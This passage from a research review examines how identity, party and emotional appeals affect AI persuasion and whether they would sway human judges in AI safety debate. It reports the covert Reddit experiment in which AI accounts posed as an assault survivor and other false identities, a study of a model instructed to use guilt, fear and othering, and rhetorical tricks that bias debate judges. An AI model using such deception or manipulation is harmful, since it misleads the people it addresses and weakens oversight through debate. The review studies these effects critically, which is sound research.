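The drop is also large compared with the benefits of tailoring. A loss of 0.34 points on this scale equals about 9 points on a 100-point scale, while giving models personal data in the *Levers* experiments added 0.43 points. The comparison is rough because DiGiuseppe and Robison studied only people who held a misconception and used a much coarser scale. Even so, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect after people had read the strongest warning against it.

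### When the model takes the other party's position

A model can also seem to belong to a side because of what it argues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that leaned liberal on that topic, one that leaned conservative, or no model. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic. After a three-minute conversation, participants chose whether to support or oppose the proposal.

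Participants moved 6.1 percentage points less toward the model's side when it argued against their own party. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that people would move about equally in both cases, and in their pilot study the difference had gone in the opposite direction. They therefore describe the result as a reversal that needs replication.

The result is also fragile, because it remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only when the researchers combine data from models told to argue and models not told to. The estimated gap was about as large for the models not told to argue, even though those models had no detectable effect on opinions overall. Either they moved people toward their own party's side and away from the other, or the measure partly reflects ordinary party differences instead of persuasion.

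Even if the finding holds up, a party label didn't cause it, because participants were never told which model they had or which way it leaned, although they could often have guessed from its arguments. A Democrat may reject an argument against gun control because it conflicts with their existing beliefs about guns, whoever makes it. An experiment can isolate the effect of the speaker's group only by varying the group while keeping the position the same.

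### Chatbots that openly speak for a party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, came closest to doing this. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and explained their view of it. They then discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke for either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. A disagreeing chatbot might begin, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I disagree with you."

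Comparing the two kinds of disagreeing chatbot shows whether people are more open to a challenge from their own side. Kim and colleagues measured how far opinions moved toward the middle of a 100-point scale. Excluding pilot participants, and compared with agreement from the person's own party, disagreement from their own party moved opinions 1.3 points closer to the middle and disagreement from the other party moved them 0.6 points closer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

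The advantage of the in-group chatbot was therefore about 0.7 points. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −1 to 2.5 points, so a modest benefit is quite possible. The subgroup results don't settle whether there is one. Among Democrats, a chatbot that disagreed with them moved opinions by 2.6 points when it seemed to belong to their own party and by 2.3 when it seemed to belong to the other. The gap was larger on topics other than the economy, at 2.8 points compared with 1.3, but these analyses were exploratory.

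In other ways, the in-group chatbot did worse. When it mostly disagreed with people, 54 percent recognized this, compared with 63 percent for the out-group chatbot. People's trust in AI was 0.50 points lower after talking with an in-group chatbot that disagreed with them than after talking with one that agreed. For the out-group chatbot, the difference was 0.26 points. People also tended to doubt that the in-group chatbot represented their party accurately.

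This suggests a limit to how much claiming party membership can help a model persuade people. A model may be believable as a fellow Democrat when it defends Democratic positions, but many Democrats need little persuading on those. If it argues against the party's position, the label starts to look false, and people may decide that the chatbot represents the party poorly instead of reconsidering the issue.

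Kim and colleagues wanted to reduce hostility between parties, not to measure the most persuasive use of a party label. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and concise and to offer well-reasoned arguments, but not to change anyone's mind about the issue. They also didn't hold information constant. Chatbots speaking for the other party wrote longer messages, which may have contained more facts.

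*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used similar chatbots, instructed to speak as supporters of the opposing party, but measured how people felt about that party rather than whether they were persuaded. Someone could feel warmer toward Republicans after a pleasant chat with a simulated one without adopting a Republican position on taxes. Kim and colleagues found that people's feelings toward the parties changed without any clear change in their own opinions.

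### False identities on Reddit

The best-known case of AI claiming to belong to social groups comes from an experiment with no published results. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and others as a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault.

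The experiment had three versions. In one, the system wrote generic replies. In another, it tailored replies to personal characteristics that a model had inferred from the user's past posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum before. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one to publish.

On this forum, people award a delta to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reported that the AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8 percent. Dataconomy reported a success rate of 18 percent for the tailored version, and rates three to six times the human average across the three versions. If all these figures counted deltas per comment, even the least successful version would have a rate of about 9 percent, which is higher than the overall rate. The reports must have used different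 denominators, so the success rates aren't reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the content of 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments, which the forum's moderators had released publicly. In 42.9 percent of comments, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience. In 46.1 percent, it referred to characteristics of the person it was addressing or of other people in the discussion. The AI did at least one of these in about two-thirds of comments.

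The system often used identity, but these numbers don't establish that identity persuaded people. The researchers didn't randomize which comments claimed a false identity, and the released archive doesn't show which version produced each comment. Three-quarters of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or research. A comment might say that its author works in a hospital and then describe a study of hospital staffing, and there is no way to tell from a delta which part changed the reader's mind.

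The identities were also mostly unrelated to party. Claiming to be a trauma counselor appeals to expertise, whether or not the reader is one too. A false claim to have survived an assault may persuade by evoking sympathy or by making the writer seem to know the subject firsthand. The published analysis doesn't include a count of how often the AI claimed an identity that the reader shared.

The experiment drew strong ethical objections. Users hadn't consented to take part or to have the system infer their age, ethnicity and politics, and the forum bans undisclosed AI accounts. The researchers contacted the moderators only after the experiment ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the principal investigator. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal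 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit considered legal action and that the university said the results would not be published.

Some of the objections also affect what the study can show. Forum members pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure the accounts they were arguing with belonged to real people. The deception was also part of the treatment, so a replication with participants' consent would be a different experiment. Researchers could still test honest versions of the appeal, for example by having a chatbot accurately tell people that a group they belong to supports a policy.

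### Why the other side's label might matter more

Experiments have shown that an out-group label reduces persuasion, but not that an in-group voice reliably increases it. This fits earlier research on party cues, which found that cues from the opposing party move people more than cues from their own. But in the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, learning where their own party's leader stood also moved people substantially. A leader's endorsement shows people what their party supports, whereas a chatbot that talks like a party member gives much weaker evidence of that.

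One possible reason for the asymmetry is that people start out seeing chatbots as fairly neutral. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's no-information group didn't have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. If people already trust a neutral model almost as much as they would trust any model, an out-group label can lower trust much more than an in-group label can raise it. An in-group label might even reduce trust by making a neutral source look partisan.

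The source of the label may matter too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the researchers told participants that ChatGPT was supposedly biased and gave them reasons to believe it. Kim and colleagues' chatbots stated their own allegiance. That claim is easy to doubt, because the chatbot is trying to persuade people and they know it doesn't vote. A warning from someone else can sound like helpful advice.

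The asymmetry could also come from how researchers designed the experiments. They tested the out-group label with explicit warnings and a model set up to persuade. They tested the in-group voice either with the party hidden or with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade. The gap might be smaller in equally strong tests of both.

The simplest test would be to add a fifth group to DiGiuseppe and Robison's design and have its members read that ChatGPT leans toward their own party. If they changed their minds more than people who read about undirected bias, the in-group label would have made ChatGPT more persuasive. If they changed their minds less, any sign of partisanship would seem to reduce persuasion. With groups the size of the existing ones, the experiment could reliably detect a gain of about 20 percent in persuasive effect, but not a much smaller one.

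Such an experiment would still not show how the label interacts with information. No published study appears to have randomized both an AI speaker's overt party label and the number of facts it presents, so researchers can't say whether an in-group label would help more when the model presents few facts than when it presents many, or whether presenting many facts would make up for an out-group label.

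## Do identity and emotional appeals do more to change what people do than what they think?

Identity and emotional appeals probably do more to change what people do than what they think, at least compared with facts, but the advantage is small. Facts are among the most effective ways for a language model to change opinions on an issue. But in a large experiment on getting people to sign petitions, facts were the least effective of eight strategies, behind appeals to emotion and to the listener's self-image. This matters for AI debate because a judge's verdict resembles both an opinion and an action.

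### Eight ways to get a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two preregistered studies of political action in the United Kingdom, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people in total. Participants rated their support for a real petition and the organization behind it, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their support again. A pop-up window then let them sign the petition by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's own website. The petitions included calls to protect trees, oppose facial recognition, and let asylum seekers work. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

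Talking with a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. That means about 20 more people in every 100 signed, which is a different measure from points on an opinion scale. The effects on donations to the organizations were also sizable.

Study 2 compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each and 2,000 to the control group. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The examples in the table are invented, and all argue for a petition to protect old trees.

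| Strategy | What the model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and injustice | "Picture a 400-year-old oak coming down for a car park." |
| Identity labeling | Build up the listener's image of themselves as someone who turns values into action | "You're clearly a person who acts on what they care about." |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | "You said woods matter to you. Would you put your name to that?" |
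| Anticipated regret | Have the listener imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | "If the oak were gone next year, would you wish you had signed?" |
| Implementation intentions | Agree on when, where and how to act | "When the petition appears after this chat, will you sign it then?" |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the issue | "Old woodland supports species that young plantations don't." |
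| Impact information | Show how one person's action leads to a measurable result | "The last petition like this got the felling stopped." |
| Mixed strategy | Choose any, all or none of the others | – |

Identity labeling draws on psychology studies in which researchers invited children to "be a helper" instead of to help, and on attempts to raise voter turnout by appealing to people's sense of self. If the listener accepts the label, not signing feels slightly out of character.

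Issue information raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of any strategy, and the mixed strategy raised it by 23.7, the most. Identity labeling and emotional activation fell in between, so neither beat issue information by more than 7.5 points. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that if all eight strategies had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have separated the best from the worst by about 4 points, and rarely by as many as 7. The gap between the mixed strategy and issue information is therefore probably real, but the order of the strategies in between is weak evidence of which works better.

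The strategies differed much more in their effects on opinions than in their effects on signing. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not significant. The largest effect on opinions was about twelve times the smallest, compared with about one and a half times for signing. Issue information was among the best strategies for changing opinions, which agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found in the *Levers* experiments.

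A strategy's effect on opinions also barely predicted its effect on actions. The correlations between the two were 0.05 and 0.18, neither clearly different from zero. A ranking of strategies by opinion change, like the one from the *Levers* experiments, is therefore a poor guide to which strategy will get people to act. Opinion and action may still be related, because the strategies' effects on signing were so similar that there was little variation to explain.

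The mixed strategy succeeded here, but in the *Levers* experiments a similar prompt did worse than information alone. Perhaps the newer models were better at choosing among strategies, or perhaps combining strategies works better for changing actions than opinions. As in the *Levers* experiments, the mixed prompt let the model choose which strategies to use, so the result can't show how much an identity appeal adds to facts.

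The right kind of facts can still motivate action. Impact information is as factual as issue information, but it is about whether a person's signature will make a difference rather than whether the cause is good. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested AI against professional canvassers at raising charity donations. They gave the AI an impact-information prompt, and its advantage over humans in changing opinions extended to donations.

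### Persuading and mobilizing

The researchers explain the difference between opinions and actions by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of unconvinced people, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. In exploratory analyses, the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition at the start, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had.

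Suppose one person rates the petition to protect trees 2 out of 7, then moves to 4 after learning some surprising facts about old woodland. Someone at 4 probably still won't sign. A second person starts at 6 and stays there, but signs after reading in the model's message that signing takes thirty seconds. A strategy that changes the first person's opinion could easily fail to get the second person to sign.

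The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions looked more stable than they were because supporters had no room to move up the scale, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. But the pattern could arise even if different kinds of appeal worked through the same psychological process. People generally sign only petitions they support, so any strategy will get most of its signatures from people who support the petition or are close to supporting it.

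Simply asking people to sign may account for much of the effect. All eight strategies included an instruction to persuade the person to sign, while the control group talked about something else and then saw the petition without any encouragement. If a simple request accounts for, say, 15 of the roughly 20 percentage points, the choice of strategy can affect only the rest, which would explain why the strategies had such similar effects. A ninth group, in which the model briefly described the petition and asked people to sign it, would show how much any of the appeals added. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to mobilizing people with AI may be getting their attention rather than finding the right rhetoric.

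Attention is hard to get outside an experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had changed their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed other participants' attitudes by 0.36. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid people to engage with the AI, and likewise warn that campaigns may struggle to get similar results. This limitation matters less for AI debate, where the judge's job is to listen to the arguments.

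Entering a name and an email address also takes little effort, and it's unclear whether the same strategies would lead someone to get vaccinated or change their diet. When an action requires more effort or sacrifice, people have more reason to consider whether the cause deserves it, so facts about the issue might matter more.

### Guilt, fear and blaming an out-group

Emotional and group pressure added little in another experiment that measured both beliefs and actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the public policy part, which had 3,603 participants, one version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, and "othering" (dividing people into an in-group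 and an out-group and attributing bad qualities to the out-group). A second version had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

Except for the share of replies with manipulative tactics, the percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Not told to manipulate | Argument cards |
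|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies containing a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| People initially opposed who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The manipulation instruction more than tripled the share of replies that used these tactics, but it had no significant effect on petition signing (up 1.6 percentage points, 95 percent interval −2.4 to 5.5) or on beliefs about policy. People rated the two versions as about equally knowledgeable, so sounding less informed doesn't seem to explain why the manipulative version didn't do better.

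This is some evidence against the idea that emotional and group pressure is much better at producing action than at changing beliefs. The evidence is limited because 70 percent of the manipulative version's replies contained none of the tactics, and the instruction covered eight tactics at once. If guilt reduced persuasion while othering increased it, the average would hide both effects.

The correlations are tentative evidence of something like that. Appeals to fear or guilt went along with less change in beliefs and behavior, while othering went along with more belief change. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't randomize the individual tactics, so the listener's attitude may have caused the tactic rather than the reverse. For example, a model might turn to guilt when a listener resists, or blame an out-group when the listener has already started complaining about one. The researchers also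 didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the AI that labeled the tactics agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult examples.

Observational evidence about real petitions also suggests that emotion and identity work differently. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research on social media posts that linked to petitions. Posts expressing more outrage got more likes and reposts, but not more signatures, and posts with words about group identity showed the opposite trend. But people who write about "us" may be promoting petitions to communities that already support them, so the words themselves may not have caused anyone to sign.

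### Is a verdict more like an opinion or an action?

Research on opinions suggests that facts will matter most to a debate judge, provided that a verdict is like an opinion. If it is more like an action, such as signing a petition, that research could underestimate the effect of identity appeals.

A verdict is arguably an opinion, because the judge only has to report which answer seems right. Mobilization works on people who agree but haven't acted, and there are none in a debate because every judge has to give a verdict. A judge who already agrees with a debater will vote for that debater without being told that they are the kind of person who acts on their values. Identity labeling would therefore lose most of the benefit in a debate that it could have in a petition campaign.

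Identity labeling also doesn't favor either side of a debate. "You're someone who acts on what they believe" applies equally well to a judge who is about to vote for the other debater. An appeal to party is different because it links one of the answers to the judge's group. None of the eight strategies in the petition study included an instruction to mention the listener's party or to say what people like them were doing, so the study provides little evidence about whether "Republicans like us choose this answer" would win votes.

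On the other hand, a verdict is a recorded choice that other people may see. A judge could privately find the case for higher immigration stronger and still hesitate to rule for it if colleagues in their party would find out. Even an anonymous verdict can express loyalty. One judge's ruling on immigration is unlikely to change the law, so being wrong has almost no consequences for the judge, while siding with their party may feel good. An appeal to loyalty could then change the verdict without changing what the judge believes.

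Some evidence suggests that people's private beliefs and public statements can differ in this way. In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. AI changed private belief in both directions, but only its arguments against a theory had much effect on what people wrote. Participants may have been reluctant to publicly endorse a claim that could embarrass them. That reluctance would have favored the truth here, but on a question that divides the parties, people may be embarrassed to give the other party's answer whether or not it is true.

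A verdict also resembles an action because both are all or nothing. In Kalla's experiment, the openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. A small change in belief can flip the verdict of a judge who is nearly undecided, whatever caused the change. Weak appeals therefore matter more in close debates, but this gives identity no special advantage over facts.

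A verdict seems closer to an opinion than to an action, mainly because the judge has no choice about whether to act. The argument from loyalty is harder to dismiss on political questions, and no experiment described here tests it. Researchers could randomize whether judges expect their party's supporters to see their verdicts, and ask every judge for a private estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. If a party appeal changed the public verdicts but not the private estimates, it would be working through loyalty. A debate that used only the private estimates would then avoid much of the problem.

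## Would the findings hold in a debate, where a judge hears both sides?

Facts would probably still matter most to a debate judge, but a small identity appeal could matter more in a debate than in a one-sided conversation. If two equally capable debaters supply plenty of facts, a slight advantage from an identity appeal can decide a close case. However, the opponent can point out the appeal, and the rules can forbid it. Researchers have tested AI debate on judges with strong prior beliefs and on judges who faced rhetorical tricks, but no published experiment appears to have tested an open appeal to a human judge's political party.

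### What is different about a debate

In the *Levers* experiments, a single model argued for one position, and nobody corrected its errors or presented the other side. A debater has an opponent who can do both. The listener's job is different too. Participants in persuasion experiments report their own opinion of a policy, while a judge has to decide which answer is right. (Salvi and colleagues' live debates had no such judge, because the person GPT-4 was trying to persuade was also its opponent.)

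*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. In their experiments, Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words and didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed. A debater who isn't told this can still guess the judge's party, but may guess wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a prompt for judging answers to math problems includes the instruction to "ignore persuasive language". That instruction is easier to follow when judging a proof than when judging a debate about immigration policy, where an appeal to loyalty may be part of the argument.

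Rules can even change the speakers' goal. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models worked together to find where they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side. Non-expert models judged correctly 62.1 percent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. A model that isn't competing has less reason to flatter the judge's party, although the experiment didn't test that.

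### A judge has to pay attention

A judge, like a participant in a persuasion experiment, has to listen. Kalla's eight-week field experiment shows how much this could matter. On a policy question with two possible answers, eight weeks of stealth persuasion had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

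In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about election campaigns. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7 percent of the people it targeted replied.

This reassurance doesn't extend to AI debate. A judge hears arguments about a stated question from speakers who openly want to win, so the open conversation is the closer match. The match is imperfect because the judge also hears a second speaker arguing the other side. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a judge knows that at least one debater is defending a wrong answer. Kalla's result also doesn't show which parts of the open conversation persuaded people, so it suggests that a judge will take in an identity appeal, but not that the appeal will persuade the judge.

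### Why a small advantage could decide a close debate

In a one-sided conversation, a model that makes 25 claims has a large advantage because its listeners are compared with a control group that hears none. In a debate, the two sides are often copies of the same model and can make about the same number of claims. Much of the advantage from information then cancels out, leaving the difference in quality between the two cases and anything else that favors one side.

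Suppose a judge who has heard both sides has a sense of how much better one case was, measured in points. This perceived margin will vary even between equally good cases, because judges notice different things and weigh them differently. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge picks whichever side seems ahead, then:

chance of winning = Φ(average margin ÷ 10)

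Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The table shows what happens if the side with the worse case (or either side, if the cases are equal) gains 2 points from an identity appeal. All the numbers are invented.

| Lead of the better case on the merits | Its chance of winning with no identity appeal | Its chance if the opponent gains 2 points from an appeal |
|---|---|---|
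| 0 points (even contest) | 50% | 42% |
| 5 points | 69% | 62% |
| 10 points | 84% | 79% |
| 20 points | 98% | 96% |

An appeal worth 2 points raises a side's chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 58 percent. If the weaker side uses it against an opponent that is 10 points better, the opponent's chance of winning falls from 84 to 79 percent. It hardly affects an opponent that is 20 points better. Training a debater to win would reward learning such an appeal, even though an experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss a 2-point effect.

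More careful judges wouldn't remove the problem in close cases. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the same appeal would win 66 percent of even contests, because random variation would outweigh it less often. Careful judging would help in lopsided cases, where a side with a 10-point lead would still win 95 percent of the time.

Whether 2 points is realistic depends on the kind of appeal. In Kim and colleagues' study, chatbots that claimed to speak for the listener's party were an estimated 0.7 points more persuasive than those that claimed to speak for the other party, with an interval of roughly −1 to 2.5. If a point of opinion equals a point of margin, which is a big assumption, 0.7 points would win about 53 percent of otherwise even contests and 2.5 points would win about 60 percent. An endorsement from a party leader could have a larger effect.

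The argument also assumes that only one side can use the appeal. If both debaters know that the judge is a Republican, both can talk like Republicans, and their signals may cancel out just as their facts do. But on a question that divides the parties, the judge's party already favors one answer. The debater defending that answer can truthfully cite Republican leaders who agree, while the opponent has to explain why a good Republican should disagree with them. The remaining advantage would then go to the debater defending the party's answer, regardless of who is more skilled.

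How much the facts cancel also depends on the rules. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4o lie, debunking conspiracy theories moved belief by only 1 point more than promoting them did. When they required accurate arguments, debunking led by 6.4 points. Suppose the two cases offset each other in a debate with the 10-point spread used above. A 2-point identity appeal by the trailing side would turn a 1-point lead into a 1-point deficit, but a side with a 6.4-point lead would still win about 67 percent of the time, down from 74. A rule against false claims could therefore protect a debate from identity appeals, even without mentioning identity, by increasing the lead of the side with better evidence. Rebuttal might do the same if it exposes false claims.

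### Arguments survive party cues, but so do the cues

One reason to expect little harm is evidence that people keep listening to reasons even when their party disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand ran a four-group experiment that set an argument against a contrary party cue, much as an honest debater might face an opponent who can cite the judge's own party. Their paper, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, covered 24 policy issues and 48 messages, according to its abstract. The messages kept their effect despite the cue, and MIT IDE reports that this held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue.

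The evidence kept its full effect when the cue was present, which helps the honest debater, but the cue kept its full effect too (*d* was about zero) and can still do harm. The effects add, as the cancellation argument requires. Suppose that for a Republican judge, the evidence for the right answer is worth 6 points, the evidence for the wrong answer is worth 5, and Republican leaders' support for the wrong answer is worth another 3. The judge then leans toward the wrong answer by 2 points, even though neither argument has lost any force.

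The effect could be larger in a real debate, because participants saw their leader's position without any justification and a debater could supply one. It could also be smaller, because Tappin and McKay found that information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues, and a judge in a good debate hears plenty of that information.

James Druckman and colleagues are more pessimistic in older work quoted by the Niskanen Center. They conclude that when the parties are polarized, partisans follow their own party however strong or weak its argument is, and become more confident in their opinions. If that were generally true, facts would do little to help a debater arguing against the judge's party. The experiment by Tappin and colleagues deserves more weight because it is newer, covers many issues and has been reproduced by Brailey and Kelly. But the effect of facts may still depend on how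 polarized the issue seems to the judge.

In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied two persuaders competing for the same listener, which isn't the main subject of either of these lines of research. They used frames, which present an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. For example, one frame might present an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech, and another as a matter of public safety. In experiments on such a rally and on managing urban growth, they found that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. Competition changed the influence of frames but didn't eliminate it.

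By analogy, a debater would gain little from repeating "people like us" in every turn, and a good argument could beat a clumsy identity appeal. But the analogy may not hold, because a frame is usually a reason to care about one side of an issue, while an in-group signal may not be a reason. The experiments therefore don't show how well such a signal would work against a strong argument.

### Rhetorical tricks in an AI debate

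Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a test of non-factual appeals in AI debate, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They built 68 debates around four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. In 64 of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim to make it stick (anchoring), flawed logic, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The side using the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the trick's influence from the strength of the case.

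The 369 judges each read one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is about the same as the effect of the 2-point advantage in the invented example. The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

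This supports the idea that something other than evidence can decide a debate when both sides draw on the same facts. The setup probably favored the tricks, though. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and didn't push any of them the other way. They also rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so the opponent couldn't respond to it.

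Identity appeals may also work quite differently from jargon. A judge has no political side to take in a detective story, and the researchers left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. They note that their effects appeared without tailoring to individual judges, so we don't know how much tailoring would add.

### Can an opponent expose the appeal?

An opponent could respond, "My opponent keeps mentioning your party because the evidence is weak." This warning would help only if it weakened the appeal more than it weakened good arguments.

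In an experiment summarized in National Affairs' *Changing parties*, Diogo Ferrari warned participants that people often adopt a position because their party holds it, and that they might think differently if they considered the policy itself. The warning weakened the effect of the party cue. An opponent in a debate could give almost the same warning, although a judge might trust it less from someone who wants to win.

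General warnings about AI persuasion have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that reading a warning before talking with a persuasive model gave participants some protection. But in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some people that the AI would try to persuade them, and their belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The second result may be better for debate, because judges who know they are hearing advocates still need to respond to good evidence.

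Judges also have to notice an appeal before they can discount it. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues asked people after their verdict whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30 percent correctly identified the side using a trick. They had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. The gap may exaggerate the benefit of noticing, since people who had already decided against a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

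An explicit "as a fellow Republican" should be easier to spot than a misleading anchor, but partisan wording without a label may not be, because readers identified GPT-4's intended party less than half the time in the role-play experiment. Exposing a subtle appeal also takes up words in a debate with a strict length limit, and the judge may think the accusation is unfair. The opponent might turn the accusation into an identity attack, since warnings that a model favors the other party can weaken factual arguments.

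Making judges justify their verdicts could help without relying on the opponent. In the detective debates, judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things such as motive, though this is only a correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before they decide, much as courts have tried checklists to reduce intuitive errors. That might help a judge notice that "people like us" doesn't support the answer. Requiring justification could backfire, however, if judges expect to defend their verdicts to members of their own party.

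### Judges who start out on one side

Early experiments on AI debate mostly ignored what judges already believed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when only the debaters could see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less consistent benefits that year when judges had the same information as the debaters. More recent studies are more relevant to identity because they choose judges for their prior beliefs.

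For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics from a pool of 650. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In others, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The models had sources to cite in both kinds of session.

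| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap comes from how badly consultancy worked for them. For skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

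The single advisor was especially harmful when it was wrong. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to make judges less likely to abandon a correct answer, which is some evidence against applying results from one-sided persuasion directly to debate.

But this was a fairly weak test of loyalty. Before hearing any arguments, skeptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges on these claims, so their general outlook wasn't biasing them much toward wrong answers. The debaters also didn't know what their human judges believed. They relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or arouse empathy. The study shows that judges with different beliefs can benefit from a debate about facts, but not what would happen if one debater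 appealed to those beliefs.

A second part of the study comes closer, though its judges were models. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the human participants, including their political stance and COVID-19 beliefs. The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters could see the persona and adapt to it, and 77.3 percent when they couldn't, so access to the persona didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. However, both debaters had the same information about the judge, so any advantage may have canceled out, and a model playing a skeptic has no real loyalty for the debaters to appeal to. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

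Carro and colleagues tested prior beliefs more strictly by balancing their sample between people who started with a correct general belief about a technology and people who started with a false one. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single advisor, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The beliefs were about matters such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed, which few people would defend out of group loyalty.

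Model judges didn't benefit as reliably. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Debate can apparently strengthen a model judge's assigned belief instead of correcting it.

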